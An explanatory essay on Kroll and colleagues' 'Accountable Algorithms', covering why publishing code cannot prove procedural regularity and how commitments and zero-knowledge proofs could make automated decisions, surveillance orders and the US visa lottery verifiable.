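# "Accountable Algorithms" (Kroll and colleagues, 2017): checking automated decisions without full disclosure

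## Why is publishing the source code not enough?

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, examines decisions made by computer programs, such as approving a loan, picking a taxpayer for audit or granting a visa. It explains how the people affected, and the courts and agencies that act for them, can check that a program did what its operator claims. Four of its seven authors, Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas and Edward Felten, worked at Princeton University. Joel Reidenberg taught law at Fordham, and David Robinson and Harlan Yu were principals of Upturn, a group that works on technology and civil rights.

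"Accountable Algorithms" disputes what it calls the dominant position in the legal literature, that transparency will solve the problem. It cites the law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale. Citron described automated decision-making in 2008 as adjudication in secret, and in 2014 she and Pasquale called the transparency of scoring systems essential. The most obvious form of transparency is to publish a system's source code, the text that programmers write and the computer executes. The paper argues that this is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

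Kroll and colleagues grant that full or partial transparency helps in many cases, and they offer their tools for use alongside transparency and auditing. They suggest that the law might require operators who decline the tools to disclose their code and inputs, at least to courts. Pasquale had argued in 2010 for "qualified transparency", so the two sides are closer than the article's opening suggests, though they disagree about what publication can establish by itself.

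The standard that Kroll and colleagues want a system to meet first is procedural regularity: the decision-maker works under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently in each case. They trace it to the constitutional principle of due process, under which the US Supreme Court held as early as 1894 that rules must be general and not made for one person. They call the rule by which a system turns the facts of a case into a decision its decision policy, and they promise four guarantees:

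- The decision-maker used the same decision policy for every decision.
- It fixed the policy in full, and recorded it reliably, before it knew who the subjects would be.
- A reviewer who has the policy and the inputs of a case can reproduce the decision.
- No interested party controls any random input.

The second guarantee stops an official from tailoring a rule to a particular person. A rule that gives extra weight to one postal code, one gender and one birth month can single out a taxpayer without naming them. A policy can meet all four guarantees and still be bad, as "Accountable Algorithms" acknowledges. The paper puts regularity first because asking whether a rule is fair is useful only if we know that the decision-maker used it.

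### What reading and testing miss

Computer scientists examine a program either by reading it without running it (static analysis) or by running it and watching what it does (dynamic testing). The article's main evidence that reading is unreliable is Heartbleed, a security flaw that exposed most internet users. It was caused by a common programming error that passed an open-source review and then sat for two years in code anyone was free to read. The best commercial tools for finding that class of error also missed it, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns their makers had anticipated. This evidence is limited, since outsiders did eventually find the flaw, and nothing suggests they would have found it sooner in secret code. Programmers can also hide flaws deliberately. In the Underhanded C Contest, they compete to write code that miscounts votes or skims money and still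 passes inspection by other programmers.

A program's behavior also depends on its environment, which the source code doesn't show. The same line can do different things depending on the version of the shared code it calls, and a program that reads the clock may behave differently from one run to the next.

Running the program fills some of these gaps, but testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A form with sixty yes-or-no questions has more than 10^18 possible sets of answers, and a machine that tried a million of them every second would need some 36,000 years. The result for one input also doesn't guarantee what the program will do with a similar one. A black-box audit compares a system's inputs and outputs without looking inside it, so when two similar applicants get different answers, the auditor cannot tell whether the program contains a special exception or whether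 the two fell on either side of a legitimate line. Access to the code helps because an analyst who can show by reading it that the program treats a whole class of inputs alike needs to test only one member of the class.

In a 2016 essay for the London School of Economics, Kroll pointed out that an agency could release all the code it says it used for a randomised decision and still have decided on a whim. The code is evidence about the decision only if someone can prove that it produced that decision. Logs are not sufficient proof, because an operator can rewrite them like any other file.

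If an agency released its code, every input and the whole operating environment, an outsider could run the program again and compare results. But this comparison doesn't work when the program makes random choices. Suppose a program gives each entrant in a lottery a random number and the lowest numbers win. A second run produces different winners, so it neither confirms nor refutes the first. An operator could therefore repeat the draw until a friend won, and the code would show no trace of it.

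A system can also change before anyone has time to study the disclosed version. Engineers keep altering search rankings and spam filters because people learn to get around them, and some machine-learning systems update their decision rule after every decision.

Machine learning raises another problem, because programmers write a procedure that derives the decision policy from data, rather than writing the policy themselves. Publishing the training code therefore reveals how the system learns but not the rule it learned. If the operator also published the trained model, anyone could run the rule on cases of their choice. But they might not be able to read the rule, and would then have to rely on testing, which runs into the same 36,000-year problem as before.

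### When disclosure does harm

Kroll and colleagues also argue that publication is sometimes undesirable even where it would work. If the US tax authority published the signs of fraud its software looks for, cheats would avoid showing them and the software would no longer catch them. A lender's formula may be a trade secret. The inputs often include medical or financial records whose release the law restricts, and the output can be sensitive too, since knowing that someone is being audited hints at their finances.

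These grounds justify different amounts of secrecy. Gaming is a serious worry where a rule relies on proxies that people can easily change, but much less of one where it relies on something hard to change, such as annual income. "Accountable Algorithms" draws this distinction in a footnote. Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold other people's files than to withhold the rule. Trade secrecy protects the operator, whose interest may run against that of the person who was refused the loan. All these grounds are weaker when the disclosure is to a judge under seal rather than to the public. However, "Accountable Algorithms" argues that even an overseer with privileged access may leak the information, and that the overseer's word may not convince a sceptic.

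### Rice's theorem and the price of proof

"Accountable Algorithms" describes a mathematical limit on inspecting source code, in addition to the practical ones. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result by showing that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack.

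No algorithm can always determine whether a program will ever print "deny". Suppose a checker could. For any program M and input x, we could write a new program that runs M on x, discards any output, and then prints "deny". The new program prints "deny" exactly when M stops on x, so the checker could be used to solve Turing's halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

Kroll and colleagues conclude that observers can never be certain a system has a desired property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem shows that no single method can settle the question for all programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one program, which is usually all that the overseer of a benefits agency has to worry about. If that program reads forms of fixed length, involves no chance and always stops within a set time, exhaustive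 testing would settle the matter in principle, and the obstacle is the time it takes. The theorem does support placing the burden of proof on whoever builds a system. Since no inspector can count on being able to analyse any given program, the builder should write it in a form that makes proof feasible and supply the proof with it.

Software verification is the field that proves invariants, which are facts about a program that hold for every input. A program's specification is the set of invariants it should have. For example, it might require that two applicants whose files differ only in the name always get the same answer. A test checks this for one pair of files, while a proof covers every pair, for instance by showing that no instruction that affects the answer ever reads the name. A separate program can then check the proof step by step, so people who rely on the proof don't have to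 trust whoever wrote it.

In 2017, verifying software was expensive specialist work. Kroll and colleagues forecast that its cost would likely "drop precipitously in the coming decades" and that wide adoption would follow. The usual example of the earlier cost is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers had verified by 2009. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day per line of code. The cost of writing proofs by hand has kept verified software out of everyday engineering more than Rice's theorem or any other theoretical limit has. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) also attributes the lack of adoption mainly to this cost.

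Proving software correct became much cheaper in 2026, because AI systems began to write the proofs. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software at roughly a twentieth to a fortieth of the supervision cost of comparable work by hand. The proof checker still missed some defects, which other tests or human review had to catch. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs rule out memory errors, the kind of bug behind Heartbleed, for any input up to 64 megabytes, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier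 testing had missed.

A few weeks later, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026). Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but a reader has to trust only the roughly 26,000 lines that state what the agents proved and how the processor works. The proofs cover one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

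The forecast about cost has therefore come true early. These results also count against the article's stronger claim about design, because the programmers of Signal and the 123 libraries had written their code before the provers began work, and Chaudhuri and colleagues left Signal's code unmodified. Design still seems to affect the cost, though. In tests for *SeVerus* (2026), a benchmark drawn from six real software projects, models succeeded less often and at greater expense as the testers removed the existing proof material around each task. As for wide adoption, however, Ammann (2026) warned in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA that the ability to verify software had not kept pace with the speed at which AI writes it.

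When proofs are easy to produce, the difficulty moves to the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, call it the current bottleneck in *The proof is in the spec*. A proof establishes that a program matches its specification, but Kroll and colleagues had already warned that the specification may be incomplete, unlawful or bad policy. Unlike memory safety, eligibility for a public benefit often has no exact definition, because legislators leave terms open on purpose, sometimes to get a bill passed and sometimes because they cannot foresee the cases.

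### Grounds to contest a decision

Someone who has lost a benefit may accept that the agency treated everybody alike but think that the rule is wrong, or that the agency got their facts wrong. A proof of consistency doesn't help them argue either point. Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, raises this objection to Kroll and colleagues. One of their tools is the zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about the data. Hicks objects that a judge who checks such a proof learns only "computer says yes" or "computer says no".

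Hicks gives the example of the British Post Office, whose accounting system, Horizon, had bugs that produced false shortfalls. The Post Office made branch managers cover the shortfalls or face prosecution. English courts presumed that a computer's evidence was reliable unless someone showed otherwise. The Post Office did not disclose its log of known errors, and no single defendant could afford to prove the system faulty. The branch managers forced enough disclosure to prove it only when they sued as a group.

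A proof that Horizon had run the same program at every branch would have been true, and it would have helped the Post Office. Verifying the accounting might have exposed the bugs, so the case is a stronger argument against proofs of consistency than against proofs in general. It is also a weak argument for publishing source code. By Hicks's account, the useful material was the error log and intelligible records of what the system had done, and the article's objections to code review don't apply to disclosing that kind of material.

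*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a way for people to test a decision without seeing the model or its training data. It distinguishes explanation from contestation. A person who is told that their risk score was 0.73 has an explanation but no means of checking it. Under Stewart's proposed "evidentiary rights", a person could respond to an adverse decision by submitting up to fifty altered versions of their own file and seeing how the score changed. In Stewart's example, an employer's software rejects a 58-year-old applicant who scored 0.42 and needed 0.60 to pass. The applicant changes the graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer must then justify the difference, though the decision is not automatically reversed.

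The supporting evidence is thin. Stewart collected 168 legal cases and found that challengers who had some access to evidence won 101 of their 109 finished cases, while those who had none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly explains much of the gap, since lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove. The coding also widens the gap, because in borderline cases Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that have a stronger case to begin with. As Stewart says, the argument for the right has to rest on fair procedure, not on these win rates.

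Testing a system with fifty queries is a black-box audit, and it has all the gaps in coverage that Kroll and colleagues describe. The gaps matter less here because a person contesting one decision only needs to test inputs similar to their own file. The cap on queries also limits what a cheat could learn about the rule. However, the person cannot discover favouritism towards somebody else, or a pattern that shows only across many applicants. The article raises both objections to any scheme in which individuals audit their own cases.

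Stewart's scheme also needs something like the article's tools in one respect. The operator must run the tests on the same version of the model that made the decision, and an operator with something to hide could substitute a less incriminating one. Stewart proposes mandatory logs, unannounced inspections and penalties, but none of these lets the applicant confirm which model the operator tested. A cryptographic commitment, a short value published beforehand that fixes a secret file without revealing it, could form the basis of such a check.

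## How can a decision be checked while the rule stays secret?

An agency can lock in its decision policy without revealing it by computing and publishing a cryptographic commitment to the program. A commitment is usually compared to a sealed envelope left in safe keeping. It is hiding, meaning that nobody can work out the program from it, and binding, meaning that the agency cannot later produce a different program that matches it. Computing the commitment also produces an opening key, which the agency keeps secret. Once the agency reveals the program and the key, anyone can repeat the computation and check whether the result matches the published commitment.

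A common way to make a commitment is to append a long random string, the opening key, to the file and run the result through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Without the key, an outsider could uncover a one-word decision by hashing "approve" and "deny" and seeing which one matched the commitment. Kroll and colleagues give the typical size of a commitment as 128 or 256 bytes, which appears to be a mistake for bits. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes.

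The agency would publish the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or the Federal Register. If a court later orders it to reveal the program, the court can tell whether the agency has replaced a discriminatory rule with a neutral one. But the commitment doesn't show that the agency ever used the program. Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment alone to the board game Diplomacy, whose players write down their moves in secret and hand them to a game master. A player can write an impossible move, so everyone has to trust the game master to check. A zero-knowledge proof replaces that trust with a calculation that checks whether the agency used the committed program, without revealing the program.

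### The three commitments

In the article's protocol, the decision-maker makes cryptographic commitments to the decision policy, the inputs of a particular case and the outcome. It then proves in zero knowledge that applying the committed policy to the committed inputs gives the committed outcome.

Anyone can check the proof, that A appeared before the applications came in, and that the same A goes with every decision. These checks confirm procedural regularity without revealing the rule or anybody's file. A woman who was refused a loan knows what she submitted and what answer she got, so if the lender gives her the opening keys to B and C, she can also confirm that the proof concerns her own file and refusal. She still won't know why the lender refused her. A court can order the lender to open A as well, then read the policy and decide whether it is lawful.

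"Accountable Algorithms" illustrates zero-knowledge proofs with two millionaires at lunch who want the richer to pay, though neither will disclose a figure. The example fits secure multiparty computation better, in which several parties compute a result from their private inputs and learn nothing else about one another's inputs. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party knows the secret and proves something about it. Neither millionaire knows both fortunes, so neither could prove who is richer.

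### A worked example

Suppose a benefits office scores an application by adding two secret numbers, 3 for income and 4 for household size, under a public rule. The office uses Pedersen commitments. To commit to a number m, it picks a random opening key r, computes 4^m × 9^r, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

| | Secret number | Opening key | Calculation (mod 23) | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
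| First input | 3 | 5 | 4^3 × 9^5 = 18 × 8 | 6 |
| Second input | 4 | 2 | 4^4 × 9^2 = 3 × 12 | 13 |
| Output | 7 | 3 | 4^7 × 9^3 = 8 × 16 | 13 |

Multiplying two of these commitments adds the numbers inside them, since 4^3 × 4^4 = 4^7, and adds their opening keys in the same way. If the total is right, dividing the product of the input commitments by the output commitment cancels the powers of 4 and leaves only a power of 9. Here, (6 × 13) / 13 = 6, which equals 9^4. The exponent 4 is the sum of the input keys minus the output key (5 + 2 − 3).

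Anyone can compute the 6, but only the office knows the exponent. If it had committed to a wrong total, a power of 4 would be left over, and the office could not express the result as a power of 9 unless it knew how to turn 4 into a power of 9. So the office has to prove that it knows the exponent, and it can do this without revealing it by a method that Claus Schnorr published in 1989:

1. The office picks a random number, k = 6, and sends t = 9^6 = 3.
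2. The checker replies with a random challenge, 2.
3. The office answers with k plus the challenge times the exponent, 6 + 2 × 4 = 14. Powers of 9 repeat every eleven steps, so it sends 3.
4. The checker confirms that 9^3 equals 3 × 6^2. Both come to 16.

Someone who didn't know the exponent could prepare an answer to one challenge but not to two. If the challenge had been 5, the answer would have been 4. Anyone with both answers could work out the exponent, because the answers differ by 1, the challenges differ by 3, and 1 divided by 3 is 4 when counting in elevens. So an office that can answer any challenge must know the exponent, and an office that doesn't know it has a one in eleven chance of answering correctly.

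The exchange reveals nothing secret, because the checker could have made it up. Given the challenge 2 and the answer 3, anyone can calculate that t must be 3. The exchange is convincing only because the office had to send t before it saw the challenge. For a proof that others can check later, the office computes the challenge by hashing t together with the commitments, so it cannot choose a convenient one.

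The toy numbers also show why real systems use huge ones. The commitment 13 opens to 4 with the key 2, and to 7 with the key 3. With the right key, it opens to any number from 0 to 10, so no amount of computing can reveal which one the office meant. But the two openings together reveal that 9 = 4^8, and anyone who knows this exponent can open any of these commitments to any number. Finding the exponent is thought to be infeasible when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

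Schnorr's method suits this example because addition fits the algebra of the commitments. A real decision policy compares values, branches and looks things up, and if the policy is secret, the proof must not reveal which of these it does. The decision-maker then needs a general-purpose proof system to prove that some program matching A, run on data matching B, gives a result matching C. *Zero-knowledge Proofs*, a thesis from New York University, likewise describes methods of Schnorr's type as efficient for algebraic statements and others, including SNARKs, as better for the rest. A SNARK is a short proof that a computation gave the stated result, and it can be checked without any exchange of messages.

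The article takes its protocol from Kroll's 2015 Princeton dissertation, also called "Accountable Algorithms". Kroll describes it as a "zero-knowledge commit-and-prove protocol" and designed it for situations where nobody can write a full specification in advance, such as when a statute is vaguely worded. The system proves what can be proved and preserves evidence about the rest for whoever must judge it later. The talk abstract *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes the result as audit logs whose integrity the public can verify. According to a footnote in the article, which refers readers to the dissertation, the methods can be inefficient for certain applications.

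### False inputs, bad rules and lost keys

The proof establishes a relation between the three sealed items, but not that their contents are correct. If a lender commits to the wrong income for an applicant, it can still prove that it processed that income correctly. In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) call a proof run on false data meaningless for the legal question, and leave that problem to contracts, outside auditors and court orders. An applicant who has the key to B is well placed to catch errors in her own file, but not errors in data the lender bought and never showed her. A decision-maker can also pass the check with a cruel or unlawful rule if it applies the rule to everyone.

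The decision-maker might not open the commitment when a court asks. It might have published a random value that was never a commitment to anything, or destroyed the key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could punish the refusal and assume the worst about the missing file, as US courts may already do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. Zero-knowledge proofs solve only part of the problem, though Kroll and colleagues say they avoid it altogether. A proof can rule out the random value by showing that the decision-maker knew a valid opening when it made the proof, but the key can still be deleted later, so the threat of punishment is still needed.

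### Surveillance orders and secret laws

The most detailed test of these ideas on a government process concerns electronic surveillance. US judges order technology companies to hand over suspects' data, and often seal the orders so that the suspects don't find out. The seals are supposed to be temporary, but courts forget about them. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, proposed giving each sealed order a public cover sheet with some basic facts. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a cryptographic version designed at MIT, called AUDIT ("Accountability of Unreleased Data for Improved Transparency").

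AUDIT uses a public ledger that participants can add entries to but nobody can remove entries from. A judge who signs an order posts a commitment to it, along with the date the seal expires. The agency then posts a commitment to the request it sends the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order, for example that it names the email address the judge approved. The company does the same for the data it hands over. If pointing to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that its request matches one of a large batch of recent orders.

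The design guards well against forged court orders. In 2016 a Brooklyn prosecutor was arrested on suspicion of forging judges' signatures to maintain an illegal wiretap on a love interest for about a year. Under AUDIT, a prosecutor who forged an order could not produce a valid proof, because the order would have no matching commitment from a judge.

Frankle and colleagues measured performance on a computer with 16 processor cores. A proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to produce, and was 287 bytes long. Checking that a request matched a single order took a few milliseconds, and checking it against a batch of 1,000 took about a third of a second. Whoever makes the proofs has to store key files of hundreds of megabytes. To produce national statistics, each judge splits a figure into twelve shares and sends one to each of twelve appeal courts, which use multiparty computation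 to calculate the totals. In a simulation, this took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges. Counting how many judges had exceeded some number of orders took tens of minutes in the larger tests.

These delays are trivial for a process that already takes hours or days. However, AUDIT's proofs only show that two short pieces of text are the same, and the longest text in the tests was 1,232 bytes. Proving that a secret program of any size ran correctly takes much more computation, so the timings are little help in estimating how long the article's protocol would take a tax authority to run.

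AUDIT also has weaknesses that no proof can fix. If an agency and a company agree to keep a request off the ledger, or to post the same false entries, nobody else will notice. Frankle and colleagues rely on trial judges to check the ledger when the data is presented as evidence, which doesn't help people whose cases never reach trial. According to the design paper, an agency's commitment may never be opened, so MIT News overstates the design when it describes the commitments as iron-clad promises to make the requests public later.

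The setup is another weak point. Proofs of this kind require a pair of public keys generated from random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, generate the keys jointly. The result is safe if at least one of them is honest and destroys its share of the random numbers.

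In AUDIT, the orders are secret but the rules are public. Goldwasser and Park's earlier paper, *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017), addresses the harder case in which the rules are secret too. Their example is the closed court that oversees US foreign intelligence surveillance. They propose a record system that the public can audit for compliance with rules it cannot read. According to the paper, nobody can back-date an entry, and officials have to account for deletions. The system could run on the Ethereum blockchain, or on Bitcoin with weaker guarantees.

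This is close to the article's protocol, with a secret law in place of a secret program. The public would learn that the agencies had obeyed a rule, but that rule might permit almost anything. The audit is useful if a court or legislative committee that the public trusts has read and approved the rule, because the proofs would then show that the agencies followed the approved rule.

### Wider legal uses

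Bamberger and colleagues make the broadest case for using zero-knowledge proofs in law. They describe a "verification dilemma", in which someone can prove a fact only by disclosing far more information. For example, a customer proving she is an adult hands over her name and date of birth. A company looking for a buyer shows its code to a firm that may turn out to be working for a competitor, as the data company TargetSmart alleged in a 2018 lawsuit.

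The paper's clearest example is a dispute over an allegedly stolen customer list. The plaintiff commits to its list, the defendant reveals its own to the plaintiff, and the plaintiff proves how many names the two have in common. The parties can also reverse roles, or keep both lists secret by producing the proof jointly. The court still has to decide whether the overlap amounts to theft. If the lists also contain notes, the parties must first agree, without seeing the notes, on a program that measures how similar two sets of notes are.

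For tax audits, Bamberger and colleagues propose that a review board publish a procedure for certifying the selection program. The procedure might limit the keywords the program can use, or run it on sample cases to look for bias. Each audit would then come with a proof that a certified program had selected the taxpayer. This goes beyond consistency, because the public could see which requirements the program had to meet. The protection is only as good as the certification procedure, but people can debate the procedure because it is public.

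They also acknowledge drawbacks. A commitment prevents tampering, but it also makes an honest mistake harder to correct. If secrecy becomes easier, organisations may keep things secret that they would once have disclosed to save the trouble of redacting them. And people who read whole files sometimes find problems nobody had thought to ask about, which they can't do if they receive only the answer to a question agreed in advance. These admissions deserve some weight because one of the authors, Shafi Goldwasser, helped to invent zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. She also co-wrote the AUDIT and secret-laws papers, so the three proposals are not independent endorsements of the idea.

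Kroll and colleagues suggest that the law might require operators to use the tools, instead of requiring disclosure only from those who decline them. Under the disclosure rule, an operator with an embarrassing decision policy would choose the proof. That would be bad for the public if the proof replaced disclosure altogether, but less so if courts keep the power to order the commitments opened, as the article assumes they will.

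### If the cryptography fails

All these guarantees assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. With Pedersen commitments, binding depends on this assumption, but secrecy doesn't. An agency that found the exponent linking the two base numbers could open an old commitment to show any policy it chose, but the exponent would reveal nothing about what the agency had sealed. Hash-based commitments have a similar weakness. If the hash function failed badly enough, an operator could prepare a fair policy and an unfair one with the same commitment, and decide later which to show the court. A break in the mathematics behind a SNARK could let an operator produce convincing proofs of false statements.

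On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect any of the schemes described here. They said that the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Pedersen commitments depend on the difficulty of one of the mathematical problems that those standards were designed to avoid, but that doesn't show that the weaknesses involve that problem.

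Newer schemes are not automatically safer either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that an AI model helped find a serious attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no system in use was affected.

The joint statement also says the weaknesses have always existed. If they turn out to affect a commitment scheme, a commitment published years ago would be weaker evidence than it seemed, because its maker might already have known how to open it in two ways. An agency can reduce this risk by committing to the same files again under a different scheme while people still trust the first.

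## How would the US visa lottery be made verifiable?

Kroll and colleagues try out their tools on the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department offers about 50,000 permanent residence visas ("green cards") a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. Applicants enter online during a thirty-day period. The department groups them by country of birth into six regions, and a computer puts each region's entries into random order. The department then works down each list to a cut-off, which depends on a formula based on recent immigration figures. Winners gain only the right to apply for a visa, and about half never get one, so the department selects around 100,000 people.

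By law, the visas must go to qualified immigrants "strictly in a random order". Some applicants suspect that the US government favours its friends. This suspicion can endanger winners, because people at home may treat a win as evidence of secret collaboration with the United States. A proof that the draw was fair therefore has to convince people who never entered it.

### The draw that didn't randomise

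In May 2011 the department announced the winners of the lottery for 2012 visas, and within days it withdrew the results. Its Inspector General, an internal watchdog, investigated. Geisel (2011), in *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process*, reported that the department had successfully used a commercial statistics program for years. In November 2010, around the time entries closed, managers decided to have a contractor write a replacement. Tests of the new program checked each region's limit and the total number of winners, but not whether the order was random.

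The computer program should have shuffled the numbered entries before picking winners, but according to a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), "it didn't randomize". It took the entries in numerical order, which was close to the order of arrival, so 98% of the winners had entered on the first two days. If entries had arrived evenly, those two days would have supplied about 7%. The other 2% of winners were selected because the database left gaps on its hard drives when entries came in too fast, then filled them with later entries. The program also selected several members of the same families, probably because relatives had entered one after another.

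The department learned of the error from public complaints. According to *Smirnov v. Clinton*, the earlier ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1,962,931 entrants had looked up their results before the department took them offline, and 22,316 of them had learned that they had won. About 78,000 other winners never found out. Some of the winners who found out had already quit their jobs, sold land or married so that a partner could come too. A group of them sued to keep their places and lost in both courts, because the regulations require a computer to rank the entries at random and a draw that skipped this step was unlawful. The department drew again in July, and most of the plaintiffs did not win the second time.

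### Why publishing everything would not help

According to Kroll and colleagues, the lottery software takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can repeat a draw and get the same winners. Their evidence is weak because the Inspector General's review they cite doesn't mention where either program got its random numbers. Many statistics packages let the user repeat a run exactly, so the old program's draws may have been repeatable.

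Even with a repeatable program, outsiders would need the entries to check the draw, and applicants don't want the public to know that they applied or what they wrote. Replacing names with record numbers wouldn't solve this, because the department could hold the draw first and then assign a winning number to anyone it liked. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether every number belonged to a real applicant.

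The lottery program can calculate all its random choices from a seed, a short random value, so that anyone with the seed and the entries can repeat the draw. But whoever picks the seed can rig the draw by trying seeds until a favoured applicant wins. Suppose that applicant has a 1% chance of winning each draw. An operator who secretly tries 100 seeds finds a winning one with probability 1 − 0.99^100, about 63%. With 459 seeds, the probability reaches 99%. The 2012 lottery had almost 15 million entries by the appeals court's count and more than 19 million by the lower court's. A computer can rank that many entries within a minute, so trying 459 seeds would take less than a day. An auditor who later repeated the draw with the chosen seed would get the same winners and find nothing wrong.

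### The redesign

The article proposes taking the choice of seed away from the department. The example below follows the proposed steps with five invented applicants competing for two places in one region. It uses small numbers and simple arithmetic in place of the long numbers and hash functions of a real system.

1. Before entries open, the department publishes a commitment to its code and another to a secret random number, here 29.
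2. When entries close, it publishes a commitment to all the applications and to the figures that determine the cut-offs. The program reduces each application to a number.
3. Someone outside the department draws a random number in public, here 64.
4. The department adds the two random numbers to get the seed, 93.
5. The program multiplies each applicant's number by the seed, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. The lowest remainders win.
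6. The department announces the results, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed code produced them from the committed applications and the seed.

| Applicant | Number from application | Multiplied by 93 | Remainder | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 17 | 1,581 | 66 | 3 |
| Bruno | 42 | 3,906 | 68 | 4 |
| Chen | 58 | 5,394 | 41 | 2 |
| Dita | 73 | 6,789 | 22 | 1 |
| Emeka | 90 | 8,370 | 88 | 5 |

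Dita and Chen win. Once the 64 is public, a corrupt official could work out that a secret number of 46 would have made the seed 110 and put Emeka first, with a remainder of 2. But the department committed months earlier to 29 as its secret number and cannot switch.

The official also can't help Emeka by moving his entry up the list, because each remainder depends only on the seed and the applicant's own entry. If the program instead assigned random numbers in sequence, reordering the entries would change who won. Kroll and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "shopping" for random values.

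Keeping the 29 secret also protects the applicants. If the whole seed were public, anyone who knew what Chen had put on her form could calculate her remainder and probably tell that she had won.

The article leaves out a full technical analysis, so it gives no estimate of how long a proof covering 15 million applications would take to produce.

### Where the public number comes from

State lotteries draw numbered balls at a public ceremony, which anyone can watch and understand. But dice can be weighted, and a cheat can freeze some of the balls beforehand and pick out the cold ones. Honest mistakes can also bias a draw. In the 1969 US military draft lottery, the organisers mixed the birthdays badly, and men born late in the year were more likely to be called up. ("Accountable Algorithms" mistakenly names the early months.) A bias of this size would do less harm in the redesigned visa lottery,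 because the balls would supply only part of the seed and nobody could tell in advance which applicants a slightly uneven set of balls would favour.

The US standards agency, NIST, runs a "beacon" that publishes a new random value every few minutes, based on quantum measurements. It is easier for a computer to use than a ceremony, but harder to trust. In 2007 NIST approved a method of generating random numbers in which the National Security Agency had very likely planted a back door. NIST is also part of the US government, so it is a poor choice for reassuring people who think the government rigs the lottery. If the department used the beacon, it would have to name the exact time of the reading in advance. Otherwise it could choose from hundreds of values a day.

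Applicants could also supply randomness themselves, by typing a PIN on the form or through their mouse movements as they fill it in. An applicant who picks her own digits doesn't have to trust anyone else's. Kroll and colleagues suggest PINs as an alternative to a number from a trusted outside organisation, but PINs alone would not stop an insider from helping a friend. Suppose there were no public draw, so the seed was just the secret 29, and each applicant's PIN served as their number. An official who knew the 29 could tell a friend to enter 7. Since 29 × 7 = 203, the friend would get a remainder of 1, the lowest possible. A public number drawn after entries close prevents this, because nobody can know it when choosing a PIN. The threat is realistic, since in 2015 a court sentenced an employee of the association behind the American "Hot Lotto" game who had installed software on the drawing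 system so that he would know which tickets to buy.

"Accountable Algorithms" favors mixing several sources of randomness. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one of them is honest and nobody can choose a value after seeing the others.

### Ways around the proof

The department could add fake entries, which the article calls "shills", and give any place they won to whomever it liked. A hundred fakes with a 1% chance each would produce at least one winner about 63% of the time, the same odds as trying 100 seeds. Kroll and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove there are no extra entries, and they refer readers to research on secure voting. If the department published a separate commitment for each entry, applicants could check that their own entries were on the list, but they could not detect fake ones.

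A rule that took effect in April 2026 might help, though its purpose is to stop fraud by applicants. According to the National Law Review, each entrant must now upload a passport scan and pay a $1 fee. If another agency collected the fees, the total collected would give an independent count of the entries. The department could also prove that no two entries used the same passport, although an official could still make up passport details.

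An official who disliked the result could also claim to have lost the opening key to the secret number and call for a new draw. One extra draw would only raise a friend's chance of winning from 1% to about 2%, but the official could repeat the excuse. A court can assume the worst about destroyed evidence, but this doesn't help in a lottery, where no list of winners counts as the worst. Giving several outside bodies shares of the secret number at the start would be safer, because they could complete the draw without the department.

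The cut-offs also leave some room for manipulation. "Accountable Algorithms" treats the lottery's decision policy as fixed by statute, but under the regulations the department selects as many entries as it estimates it will need to use up the visas. In some years it has selected more winners later. An official who saw a friend just below the cut-off could raise the estimate. To prevent this, the department would need to commit to the estimate, and to a rule for any later rounds, before the draw.

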